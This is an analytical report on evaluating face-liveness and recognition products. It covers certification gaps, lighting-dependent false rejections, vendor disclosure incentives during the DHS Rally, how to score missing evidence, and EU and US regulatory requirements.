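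Volunteers photographed themselves with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. All of them used an app that gave instructions on the screen and took the picture automatically, in light as bright as an office (600 to 650 lux). About half also took pictures in office light and in low light (0 to 20 lux) while a staff member guided them and checked the pictures.

Howard and colleagues then ran the pictures through each product. They counted a failure to respond as a rejection and judged each product on the phone where it performed worst. The table shows the share of genuine users each product rejected on that phone, against a benchmark of 3%.

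| Product | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Met the 3% benchmark | 7 of 9 (78%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |

Product C appeared to work perfectly until testers dimmed the lights. It then rejected 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Galaxy. A tester who had only the Galaxy would have found a small problem. Across all nine products, differences between phones were almost as large as differences between vendors.

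Howard and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate how low light and automatic capture affect a typical product. Low light multiplied the odds of a wrong rejection by about four, and automatic capture doubled them. A typical product that rejected 1.4% of genuine users in office light would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The study did not test the two together, although a customer alone at home in the evening would face both. If both multipliers apply together, the typical product would reject about 10% of such customers.

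The automatic app differed from the office set-up in more than one way. Nobody helped the volunteers, the light was warmer, and the iPhone software cropped faces differently from the Android software. The study therefore cannot show which of these changes caused the extra rejections.

It also measured only how often the products rejected genuine users. The testers presented no prints, screens or masks, so the results don't measure how often the products miss attacks. Product G may be excellent or poor at stopping a mask.

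The findings still matter for security. Nearly everyone who uses a bank's app is a genuine customer, and each one wrongly rejected may complain. Howard and colleagues warn that operators may respond by relaxing the settings, which lets more attacks through even in good light.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the scores of live faces and of fakes both follow bell curves, with the average live face four standard deviations above the average fake. A threshold that rejects 1% of live faces then accepts 4.7% of fakes. Poor light lowers the scores of live faces until the same threshold rejects 5.4% of them, so the bank lowers the threshold to get back to 1%. The new threshold accepts 17% of fakes if the fraudster attacks in good light, such as by a window at noon, where the fakes' scores have not dropped.

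### From the certificate to the deployed product

The version is the first thing to compare, because iBeta warns that a result is valid only for the version it tested and that newer or older ones may not conform. Its list of letters shows that Identy passed Level 1 in August 2025 with version 6.1.0 and Level 2 in October with version 6.3.0, so the two letters do not show that any single version passed both levels. Both phones in the October test relied on the same server software, but the letter gives no version number for it. This omission is common, and it matters because a vendor can replace a model on its server without changing the app on the customer's phone.

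Vendors also tend to describe test results more broadly than the original reports do. *ISO/IEC 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Testing* (Singh, 2023), a report for the laboratory BixeLab, covers BRYK.ID, an Australian identity app that used version 9.6.30 of FaceTec's server software. The app stopped all 2,100 attacks. FaceTec lists the result among its own tests and shortens the version to "v9.x".

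The threshold is harder to check. Under FIDO's rules, the vendor chooses it and the laboratory keeps it fixed throughout the test. If a bank later loosens it, the bank is running a setting the laboratory didn't test, but the certificate still looks valid. The certificate that the FIDO Alliance (2024) issued to iProov lists an attack acceptance rate of 0.00% and a false rejection rate of 0.14%. It omits the threshold and the software version, so a buyer has to get both from the vendor.

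A third gap is the range of devices and lighting tested. Under FIDO's rules, laboratories will not necessarily test environments that make the product reject more genuine users. A product that behaved like C could therefore earn a certificate in good light, and the operator would discover the problem when the light got worse in winter.

The list of attacks in a test is worth reading closely. Singh's 14 types were prints, photographs and videos on screens, simple animations, a paper mask and a face printed on a stretchy balaclava. They did not include a silicone mask or a live face swap, and Singh states that the result gives no information about attacks outside the test. The recorded volunteers blinked, smiled and moved their heads, but not in the way the app expected, so their videos were easier to reject than those of a fraudster who had watched the app first. iBeta, by contrast, tailors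 its artefacts to the movements a product requests.

In FIDO's programme for remote identity checks, the vendor documents its protections against injection, and the laboratory verifies that the documentation meets the requirement, without having to attempt an injection. A buyer who needs evidence on injection has to ask for a separate test.

### Why separate passes do not add up

A system can be insecure even if each component has perfect test results, because the weakness can be in how the app connects them. Suppose a bank buys a liveness check and a face matcher that passed tests at different laboratories. Its app sends the first second of video to the liveness check and a frame from the third second to the matcher. A fraudster shows his own face and then raises a photograph of the customer. The liveness check correctly detects a living person, the matcher correctly matches the photograph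 to the customer, and the app lets the fraudster in.

Multiplying the error rates of separate checks can also mislead. If three checks each accept 30% of attempts at an attack, only 2.7% of attempts pass all three when the errors are independent, but 30% pass when the same attempts fool every check. The optical illusion in *Ghost Attack* is a reason to expect overlap, because it passed all three kinds of check together, with acceptance rates of up to 32.75%. The matching threshold in those experiments allowed 5% false matches, so a bank's stricter setting would probably stop more of the attempts. Even so, a bank could not have predicted the combined rate from a separate certificate for each check.

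The nine-product study contains a milder case of the same problem. Seven products met the benchmark on staff-checked pictures, but only four of them also met it on pictures from the automatic app. The other three failed when different capture software supplied the images, although their liveness software was unchanged.

iBeta distinguishes tests of the liveness check alone, of the liveness check with the quality checks around it, and of the full system including the matcher. Singh's report belongs to the narrowest kind and explicitly excludes matching and end-to-end operation. FIDO goes further. Its FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* describes a scenario test of the whole path from the user interface to the match.

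FIDO's face programme leaves it to another certificate to establish whether the identity document is authentic, so a product could correctly match a fraudster to his own photograph on a forged passport. In FIDO's programme for login devices, laboratories switch off automatic template updating before they test. This is reasonable because a template that changes during the test would make the results harder to interpret, but it means the test cannot reveal whether an attacker could gradually take over an account through poisoned updates.

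### New attacks and old results

A laboratory chooses its artefacts once, whereas attackers keep trying until something works and then share it. If 99 of 100 possible mask recipes almost never fool a product and one succeeds 40% of the time, a laboratory that picks 14 recipes at random has an 86% chance of missing the effective one.

Developers can also prepare for a test they know. For example, a recogniser trained on RobFace's public images got an inflated score. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend collecting new data or using sequestered data, which testers keep secret from developers. FIDO instead requires laboratories to give vendors the recipes and materials well in advance. This is fair to vendors and keeps laboratories consistent, but it means the test measures defences that vendors have had time to prepare. FIDO partly compensates by having the laboratory tailor four of the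 eight harder artefact types to the product's technology.

New artefacts continue to appear. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) presents a mask made of nylon and calls detection of previously unseen attack types "a persistent challenge", although it describes large pretrained models that need few or no examples of a new attack as promising. Testers can measure the problem by keeping some artefact types secret and reporting the miss rates for familiar and unfamiliar types separately. If a product misses 1% of familiar artefacts and 20% of unfamiliar ones, the second figure better predicts how it will perform against next year's fraud.

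Some vendors pay outsiders to find unfamiliar attacks. FaceTec offers a total of $600,000 and reports that nobody has claimed a reward in more than five years. This is some evidence of security, because participants can choose their own methods. It would be stronger evidence if FaceTec published how many skilled people had tried and for how long. A fraudster with a working attack might also leave the reward unclaimed because using the attack could earn more.

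The certification policy of the FIDO Alliance (2024) requires a new face verification certificate after three years, with six months' grace, so iProov's certificate, issued in July 2024, runs until January 2028. A product can lose certification earlier. FIDO then removes it from the public list but does not announce a suspension, so buyers should check the list instead of relying on a saved copy of the certificate.

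Attacks and tests can change a lot in three and a half years. When FIDO issued that certificate, neither the nylon mask paper nor *Ghost Attack* had been published, and iBeta did not yet offer its Level 3 test with hyper-realistic masks. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta's biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, iBeta added that test because clients asked for it as attackers became more sophisticated.

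A fixed expiry date for a test result works best as a backstop, since some changes should end the result sooner. FIDO requires the vendor to write an impact report after a significant software update or the discovery of a vulnerability, and then decides whether the product needs another test. For login devices, a laboratory may retest major software changes on recordings from the original test. This is a good way to find out whether an update broke something, but it doesn't cover attacks that were missing from the original test.

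Under a stricter rule, an assessor can stop counting a result towards the deployed system when the operator changes the threshold or the capture software, or when the vendor replaces any model in the chain. The result should not count again until someone has repeated at least the tests that the change could affect. When a new attack is published, the earlier results still hold for the attacks they covered, so the assessor only has to add a test for the new attack, provided that the system's likely attackers have the resources to carry it out.

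### The case for standard tests

Vendors and laboratories can fairly reply that a test with known limits is much better than none. FIDO argues that a shared procedure, carried out by laboratories it trains and audits, saves each bank from running its own programme, and that buyers may not trust a one-off test by a single laboratory. iBeta caps the cost of materials at $30 per artefact for Level 1 and $300 for Level 2, so that every vendor faces roughly the same attacks.

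A clean result also rules out bad products. If half of all printed photographs fooled a product, the chance of no successes would be about 1 in 33,000, even counting the 150 tries as only 15 independent ones. Most fraudsters will start with a cheap attack, so blocking prints and screens removes a large part of the danger. A bank choosing between a product with a recent Level 1 pass and an untested one should take the first.

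A pass is less useful for comparing products than it looks, because it doesn't show how many genuine users a product rejects. iBeta at first set no limit on this rate, then set one of 20%, and later lowered it to 15%, so older letters may hide larger differences between products. iBeta also notes that its levels differ significantly from FIDO's similar-looking ones. A buyer can compare two products properly only if the same laboratory tested both under the same rules and both vendors provide the full reports with the error rates.

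## Why does a lack of published evidence rule out a positive score?

A positive score means that someone has shown that a system resists a given attack or misuse. If nobody has published evidence of this, an assessor who gives a positive score is claiming more than the evidence supports. The assessor may be right about the product, but a bank that relies on the score has no way to check.

A positive score for an attack means that published evidence shows the system resists it, so an assessor cannot give one without that evidence. "Published evidence" means test results, certificates or audit findings that an outsider can read and trace to a named system and version. A system without such evidence is not necessarily weak.

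### Three possible findings

An assessor who can only choose between "secure" and "insecure" has to guess whenever evidence is missing. A third option makes the guess unnecessary:

- *Shown to resist.* Published tests of the version in use cover this attack, and the system stopped it often enough to meet a limit that the assessor set in advance.
- *Shown to fail.* Published tests or a documented incident show that the attack works against this system.
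- *Not shown.* No published evidence settles the question either way.

Each finding applies to one attack. A bank's app may have a good published result for printed photographs, a bad one for silicone masks and none for injected video. A negative finding also needs evidence, so the assessor can't write "shown to fail" just because a vendor seems evasive or similar products failed.

A result may be "not shown" for several reasons. Perhaps nobody has tested the system, or the vendor has a report and keeps it private. The certificate may cover an older version, or a laboratory may have published the result under an alias. The assessor should record the reason, because the bank would respond differently to each, for example by commissioning a test or asking for a document. He should also record where he searched and whether he asked the vendor, since "not shown" could otherwise mean only that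 he didn't look.

### What silence does to the odds

A lack of published results can still be evidence that a system is weak. Suppose that half of 200 systems are robust, and that vendors publish test results for 60% of the robust systems and 10% of the weak ones, perhaps because those passed an easy test. Then 40 robust systems and 90 weak ones have no published results. A system without published results therefore has about a 31% chance (40 of 130) of being robust, down from 50%.

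In general, let p be the chance that a system is robust before the assessor looks for evidence, r the share of robust vendors who publish, and w the share of weak ones who do. After silence, the chance is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − w)].

A lack of published evidence makes it less likely that a system is robust if r is greater than w, and more likely if r is less than w. If r and w are equal, it doesn't change the likelihood. The figures below are invented.

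| Chance before | Robust vendors who publish | Weak vendors who publish | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% | 49% |
| 50% | 10% | 30% | 56% |
| 90% | 60% | 10% | 80% |

In the second row, nearly every good vendor publishes, so a lack of published evidence is a serious warning. In the third row, hardly any vendor publishes, so a lack of evidence means almost nothing. Backdoor tests probably belong in the third row, since vendors rarely publish any.

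In the fourth row, a lack of published evidence raises the chance that a vendor is robust, because weak vendors publish more often than robust ones. This could happen if weak vendors bought easily obtained certificates to reassure customers while the best suppliers worked for governments that forbade them to publish. It could also happen if a law required companies to report break-ins, because companies with none would have nothing to report.

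None of these rows justifies a positive score. Even in the last row, the 80% chance of robustness comes from what the assessor believed about vendors in general, and one in five of the silent vendors is weak. The estimate may help a bank decide which product to test first, but it doesn't show whether this product stops a silicone mask.

### Why good vendors would normally publish

Economists have an argument for expecting robust vendors to publish more often. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) separately showed why buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news.

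Suppose five vendors sell products with quality scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each vendor knows its own score and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average, 50, so the vendor with 90 gains by publishing its score. The other four average 40, so the vendor with 70 now gains by publishing, which lowers the average of the rest to 30. The vendors with 50 and 30 then publish for the same reason. Only the vendor with 10 is still silent, and buyers can work out its score. Economists call this process unravelling.

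Unravelling stops early if publishing is expensive, as Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose that publishing costs a vendor the equivalent of 25 quality points. The vendors with 90 and 70 still publish. The vendor with 50 would be left with only 25 if it published, so it does better by staying silent. Buyers then value it at 30, the average of the silent vendors with 50, 30 and 10. Buyers still expect a silent vendor's product to be below average, but the silent group now includes a product of average quality.

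A second condition is that buyers know the seller has a result. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If some sellers have no information, a seller with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. Liveness checks fit this case well, because a bank usually can't tell a vendor that failed a private test from one that never took it.

The theory also requires buyers to draw the right conclusion, and many don't. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more for a higher guess, and the second for a more accurate one. The first players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones. Many second players guessed too high when the number was hidden, although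 they improved when they repeatedly learned the true numbers.

Cinema audiences make a similar mistake. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that films that distributors withheld from critics before release earned 20% to 30% more than comparable films that critics had seen, apparently because some people didn't realise that a film without reviews was likely to be bad.

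Bank procurement staff may be more suspicious than filmgoers, but they seldom learn which of the products they accepted or rejected were weak, so they get little of the feedback that helped in the experiment. A score sheet should therefore have "not shown" written where evidence is missing, because readers may interpret an empty cell too generously.

### Who came forward after the Rally

The Remote Identity Validation Rally provides a rare test of the theory because its organisers published results for every entry, including those whose vendors stayed silent. They listed the 18 liveness checks under aliases, with A for active systems and P for passive ones, and vendors could choose whether to reveal which entry was theirs. At least five vendors did, accounting for seven entries.

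| Vendor | Entry | Minimum for missed attacks | Minimum for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | A5 | Met | Met |
| Paravision | P9 | Met | Met |
| Identy | A2 | Met | Not met |
| Incode | A4 | Met | Not met |
| Incode | P1 | Not met | Met |
| Aware | A1 | Not met | Met |
| Aware | P2 | Not met | Met |

Two of these rows depend on elimination. Incode reports only that A4 met three of the four minimums for active systems. According to Biometric Update, just two active entries met the minimum for false alarms. Those were Idemia's A5 and Aware's A1, so A4 must have missed that minimum. The three active entries that met the minimum for missed attacks are therefore A2, A4 and A5, and A1 fell short.

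All four entries that met the minimum for missed attacks have now been identified, compared with only 3 of the 14 that fell short (21%). The other eleven are still anonymous as far as these announcements show. Any vendors that have come forward since must be among those eleven.

Readers who relied on the announcements alone would overestimate how much of the market meets the minimum, because four of the seven named entries met it (57%), compared with four of all 18 entries (22%).

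Vendors also came forward in roughly the order that unravelling predicts. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced its result on 5 March and Paravision on 12 March. Theirs were the only entries to meet every minimum. Identy, whose system missed no attacks but raised slightly too many false alarms, followed on 19 March. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* described IDEMIA and Paravision as the only other vendors "sufficiently emboldened by their results" to reveal that they had taken part. Aware came next, then Incode. An earlier DHS round, also with anonymous results, followed the same pattern. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that ID R&D identified itself as the developer of a passive system that had detected every attack.

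A bank should be careful about applying this to a particular company, because a company that has never mentioned the Rally may not have entered. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent vendor entered, and assumes that vendors who stayed away are as good as those who entered. An anonymous entrant certainly missed the minimum, while a vendor that stayed away would have had a 22% chance of meeting it. The silent vendor's chance is then 0.8 × 22%, or about 18%, which is only four percentage points lower. If the bank learns that the vendor did enter, the chance falls to zero.

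The anonymous results also show why evidence has to be traceable. Entry A6 was the worst active system in every category, according to Biometric Update, and someone may be selling it. But an assessor can't write "shown to fail" beside any company's name, so the Rally's finding is "not shown" for every vendor that might be behind A6.

### What vendors leave out when they publish

Vendors who discuss their results publicly still choose what to mention. Biometric Update reports Aware's statement that its active system blocked every class A and B attack. Since that system fell short of the minimum, it must have let through too many class C attacks. Incode's announcement gives no missed-attack rate for either of its entries, but it does explain how the organisers calculated the rate. They reported the worst subtype within the worst attack class, so a system that missed 13% of one subtype and none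 of three others would be listed at 13%. Incode calls this conservative, although an attacker would also choose the subtype the system detects worst.

Incode's summary of the Rally's document-checking track is more misleading. Incode claims the "lowest document fraud rate" of the systems tested, which it abbreviates as DFRR. In the Rally, DFRR means document false rejection rate, the share of genuine documents that a system rejects. According to Biometric Update, Incode's rate was a very good 0.6%, but its system also accepted 13.79% of fraudulent documents, too many to meet the minimum for security. A reader of Incode's page could easily conclude that the system was the best at stopping fraud.

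An assessor should therefore take the figures from whoever ran the test and use the vendor's announcement only to learn which system they belong to. But the announcements by Idemia, Identy, Incode and Paravision give no software version, so a bank still has to ask whether it would be buying the version that was tested. Idemia didn't give its alias either, and Biometric Update worked it out from the claim that Idemia had met every minimum.

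DHS plans to name vendors in the third Rally, so they won't be able to hide a bad result. But a vendor that expects to do badly can stay away. Anonymity may have attracted weak entrants, and without them nobody would know that only one of twelve passive systems met the minimum for missed attacks. Naming vendors makes the results more useful to a buyer of one product, but possibly less representative of the market.

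### How blanks can raise an average

Assessors often combine findings into one score, which depends heavily on how they treat missing results. Suppose two vendors sell the same product. Vendor A publishes results for all five families of attack and misuse, while Vendor B publishes only its best result.

| Attack or misuse | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| False faces | Resists | Resists |
| Injected video | Resists | Blank |
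| Altered appearance | Fails | Blank |
| Corrupted data | Resists | Blank |
| Misuse of results | Fails | Blank |
| **Score if blanks are left out** | **60%** | **100%** |
| **Score if a blank earns half a point** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Score if a blank earns nothing** | **60%** | **20%** |

Leaving blanks out of the score gives Vendor B a perfect score for hiding four of its five results. It also gives Vendor A a reason to publish less. Withdrawing one of its two bad reports would raise A's score from 60% to 75%, and withdrawing both would raise it to 100%, although the product would be no safer.

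Giving half a point for each blank would give B the same score as A, which has shown three times as much resistance. Filling each gap with the average of other vendors' published results would also overrate a vendor that publishes nothing, because published results come disproportionately from strong systems, as the Rally's announcements show.

Only the last method gives no credit for missing evidence. But a reader may take B's 20% as a measurement and think that B's product is worse than A's, when it is the same product. Reporting a range avoids both problems. B's score is between 20%, if every missing result is a failure, and 100%, if every one is a success. A's is exactly 60%. The width of the range shows how much a vendor has left unproven, and B can narrow it by publishing the missing results.

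### Two scorecards in use

The same problem has come up in real scorecards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main AI models. Its 100 indicators cover subjects such as training data, computing power, risk tests and the effects of a model once people use it. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, although changes to the indicators may explain part of the fall.

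The index's scores would be wrong for judging security because they measure disclosure, and a company can score well by describing a poor product thoroughly. Wan and colleagues also found that published tests are often of limited use to outsiders because companies explain too little about their methods, and that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. An assessor of face analysis systems has the same concern about software that developers trained on a public test suite.

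The way Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) treats companies that don't cooperate is a better model. The researchers asked companies to submit a report about themselves, and 30% of those contacted agreed, down from 74% a year earlier. For six of the companies that didn't submit a report, the researchers searched for public information and scored what they found. Leaving out five of those six (all but Anthropic) would have raised the average score from 41 to about 53.

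The average still misses some non-responses, because the team contacted 23 companies and scored only 13. If the other ten had averaged 15 points, as the three lowest-scoring companies did, the average for all 23 would have been about 30. Readers therefore need to know which companies a scorecard leaves out, as well as which answers are missing.

The index also fits the theory that companies disclose in response to incentives. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If that is right, unravelling can stop once a vendor looks no worse than its main competitors.

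Radiya-Dixit's 2022 audit of British police forces treats missing evidence more strictly. Each yes-or-no question scores one point for "yes" and zero for "no" or "unknown or inaccessible to the public", with no partial credit. The auditor may use only public information, because one purpose of the audit is to measure how open the police are.

Radiya-Dixit applied the audit to South Wales Police's trial of live face recognition from 2017 to 2019, the Metropolitan Police's ten live trials from 2016 to 2019, and a trial of a phone app in South Wales from 2021 to 2022. All three fell below the audit's minimum ethical and legal standards.

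A zero for unpublished information is the correct answer to some questions. Six of the audit's 19 legal questions are explicitly about whether the police have published something, such as the demographic make-up of a watchlist. If the public can't find it, the answer is no. Other questions are about what the police do, such as whether officers check the watchlist against its source shortly before each deployment. A force that always checks but never mentions it would get the same zero as a force that never checks. The audit requires an explanation with each score, which can preserve the difference, but the subtotals only count the points.

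In the audit, Radiya-Dixit criticized the Metropolitan Police for not publishing an evaluation of racial or gender bias before its live trials. The criticism was correct, but it did not establish that the software was biased. Under the rule used here, the finding at that point would have been "not shown". The later, reassuring test at thresholds of 0.6 and above could have changed the finding to positive for the tested software at those settings, but not for the earlier trials, which used a lower threshold.

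### Does publication help attackers?

In its 2023 test of liveness checks, NIST named the developers and published their error rates for all nine types of attack, but described only the types that several developers could detect well.

Ngan and colleagues originally intended to describe none of the nine attack types. They wanted developers to build defences that also work against unknown attacks, instead of tuning their software to the test, and they point out that real attackers don't disclose their methods either. All nine types were already public knowledge, so NIST withheld only which of them worked best.

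Under this compromise, a bank can see that the best algorithm missed 13% of type 4 impersonation attempts, but not whether type 4 is a cheap paper mask or something that takes an expert weeks to make. It also helps attackers slightly, because they learn that some published method works against a named product and can try the candidates one by one. But NIST's example shows that evaluators can publish error rates without explaining how to carry out the attacks, and a positive score requires only enough detail to tell which kinds of attack a test covered.

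Secrecy protects a system less when attackers can test it themselves. A fraudster can open his own bank account, hold up masks to the app at home and see which ones work. Keeping test results from him achieves little and mainly leaves other banks uninformed. A wanted man can't practise on a watchlist camera, because each failed attempt may get him arrested, so a report that a particular hat defeats the camera would help him a great deal. The camera's operator can still publish how often face coverings defeat it without describing the ones that worked best.

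Publishing even a rate can be dangerous, for example if it reveals a serious flaw that the vendor hasn't repaired. The vendor then has a good reason to delay publication. Until then, the finding stays "not shown", which accurately describes what the public knows.

### Small vendors and confidential audits

Testing is expensive for a small company. The European injection test takes a laboratory at least 30 person-days at its High level. At a hypothetical rate of $1,500 a day, that costs at least $45,000, which is 9% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500,000 but 0.009% for one that earns a thousand times as much. A rule that rewards published tests could therefore favour large vendors whose products are no better.

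Small vendors may not be able to afford to publish, which is a good reason to interpret their silence differently. Suppose 15% of small vendors with robust products can afford to publish, compared with 10% of those with weak ones. Silence then lowers the chance that a small vendor's product is robust only from 50% to 49%. But the bank still doesn't know whether a mask will fool the product, and fraudsters will attack it whatever the vendor's size. The finding should stay the same, with a note that cost may explain the lack of published evidence.

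Cheaper tests can supply some of the missing evidence. A small vendor can start with printed photographs and screens, which need little equipment, and publish the method with the results so that others can repeat the test. Several customers can share the cost of laboratory testing. A bank can also run the tests itself and publish the results, since the rule doesn't require the vendor to pay for the evidence or produce it.

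Confidential audits are a harder case because the evidence exists. A vendor may let a bank's security team read a full laboratory report under a non-disclosure agreement, and that report can be more informative than any public certificate. The bank should use it in its own decision and can record a positive finding in its internal files. But an assessor who publishes scores for others should not base a positive score on it, because readers can't check the report or tell whether the vendor withheld worse ones.

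Often the vendor can publish a summary and keep the sensitive details private. FaceTec (2025) lists the laboratory, date, software version and result of each of its outside tests, and refers to a pass letter for each. In one entry, testers spent 200 hours trying to break into the system (penetration testing) and found no vulnerabilities of medium severity or above. An assessor can use such a list to see whom to contact and which version to ask about. The laboratory's own letter is better evidence, since FaceTec's descriptions of the levels and versions don't always match the originals. The summary should also list failed and abandoned tests. If a vendor took six tests and publishes only the two it passed, readers will overestimate the product, for the same reason that the Rally's announcements make the market look better than it is.

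### The vendor that publishes a failure

A rule about publication can also seem unfair to honest vendors. Suppose two products both accept silicone masks. One vendor publishes the result and gets "shown to fail", while the other publishes nothing and gets "not shown", which looks better. In the first example above, a product with no published result still has a 31% chance of being robust to this attack, while a product shown to fail has none. A vendor that has a weak product and cares only about its rank should therefore publish nothing.

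The rule can't remove this advantage, because the two findings give the reader different information, but it limits the advantage by never giving a positive score for missing evidence. A buyer such as a bank can remove the rest by requiring published evidence of resistance to masks before it signs a contract. The silent vendor and the honest one are then both ineligible, and the silent vendor gains nothing by hiding its result. The honest vendor may even be ahead, since it has told the bank what it needs to repair and can publish a new test when the repair is done.

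Vendors do sometimes publish results that embarrass them. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* includes the false-alarm result that kept Identy's system from meeting every minimum. The rate was 3.4% on Android and one percentage point over the 5% limit on the iPhone. For a bank whose customers mostly use Android phones, that breakdown is more useful than a simple pass or fail.

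## What should a full assessment contain, and how would it be scored?

In a full assessment, a reviewer answers one question about each of the five families of attack and misuse, using published evidence about the system as deployed. The overall result can be no better than the weakest answer. The main official rules in Europe and the United States require only parts of this assessment, and only from some operators, and none of them requires a shop to test whether a false beard fools its age check.

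### What the rules already require

The EU AI Act has the widest list of attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the legal text, which requires "high-risk" systems to have protection, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, poisoned ready-made models, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. Confidentiality attacks presumably include rebuilding a face from a stolen template.

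Article 15 sets no test method or pass mark. It requires providers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed. Its cybersecurity paragraph concerns "unauthorised third parties", so it doesn't cover a police employee with a valid login. Article 26(10) separately requires authorisation for certain police searches.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk biometric uses that the Act lists, partly because technical standards were late. The original date was 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Systems in use by the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A casino that installs a watchlist camera in November 2027 could therefore run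 it for years without having to comply with Article 15.

Many face analysis systems will never come under the article. The list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, covers remote identification, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition, and excludes verification. Identification is "remote" if it happens without the person's active involvement, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The table applies these criteria to several systems, using examples from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, and adds the two sets of identity rules discussed below.

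| System | EU AI Act | NIST identity guidelines | ETSI identity rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie check for a new online account | Not high-risk | Apply to providers that follow them | Apply to trust service providers |
| Stadium ceiling cameras, searched after an incident | High-risk | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Stadium entry camera that visitors step in front of | Not high-risk | Do not apply | Do not apply |
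| Age estimate at a vending machine | Not high-risk | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Drowsiness monitor | Not high-risk | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Emotion scoring of callers to a call centre | High-risk | Do not apply | Do not apply |

Age estimation falls outside the high-risk category because EU data-protection law doesn't treat age as a sensitive characteristic. Drowsiness monitoring also falls outside it, because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. The two stadium cameras may use the same software and the same list of banned people. By the same reasoning, a casino camera that guests must face at the door is probably not high-risk, while one in the ceiling is. The Commission could still change this reading, since its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and leave the final interpretation to the EU's Court of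 Justice.

The Act has also banned some uses since February 2025. *Article 5* prohibits building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV. It also prohibits inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live face recognition to identify people in public places unless an exception applies, such as a search for a missing person. A reviewer should check for these bans first, because a banned use is illegal however well the system resists attacks.

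The American guidelines, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), are more specific about testing. They require companies that verify people's identities to have independent bodies periodically test both their recognition and their attack detection. The companies must also assess performance in conditions substantially similar to real use, on the devices their users are expected to have. A product that rejects two thirds of iPhone users in dim light, as one did in Howard and colleagues' study, should have trouble passing such an assessment.

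The latest revision of the NIST guidelines also adds controls for injected video and deepfakes. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has turned the new requirements into criteria that assessors can check, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. But the guidelines define biometrics as the automated recognition of individuals, which leaves out estimates of age, drowsiness or emotion. Their biometric rules for identity proofing allow a company to search its records for duplicate applicants, but don't cover watchlist cameras in stations.

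In Europe, the strictest testing duties fall on qualified trust service providers, companies that issue legally recognised electronic signatures and similar credentials. Singal reports that the end-2026 deadline under rules from the standards body ETSI covers presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching accuracy. The standard, ETSI TS 119 461, applies to identity checks in person, by video call and without staff present. Its "Extended" level requires a High-level certificate for detecting injection attacks and an equivalent liveness assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Keyless High-level biometric IAD test by CLR Labs first in deepfake protection*. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* connects this testing to a separate deadline for aligning with the EU's revised electronic identity law, which passed on 21 May 2026.

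Even here, two auditors may reach different conclusions. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet onboarding can’t wait for biometrics security standards completion* quotes government agencies that find the ETSI document abstract and say current requirements "leave room for interpretation during audits". The deadline's three subjects also don't include corrupted training data or misuse by staff. The rules concern proving who someone is, so they don't apply to estimating age or searching a crowd with a camera.

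### Two assessments that the public can barely use

The UK government's catalogue of AI assurance techniques describes two security assessments of face recognition. Both went well beyond an ordinary accuracy test, but neither entry contains a result that another buyer could use.

*Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks*, by the AI-testing company Advai, describes attacks on a system that people use to log in. The testers tried to get past the face match and the liveness check with manipulated and fake images. They also tried "feature space" attacks, which target the numbers a model computes from a face instead of the visible picture.

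Advai found that the model was biased with respect to beards, glasses and features linked to sex, and recommended more varied training data. It also identified features that "led to successful manipulation", so at least some attacks apparently worked. The entry doesn't include the number of successful attacks, the vendor, product or version, or the comparative rating it mentions for non-technical readers. Sarridis and colleagues' results with drawn-on stubble make the finding about beards plausible, but a bank can't tell whether Advai tested the software in its own app.

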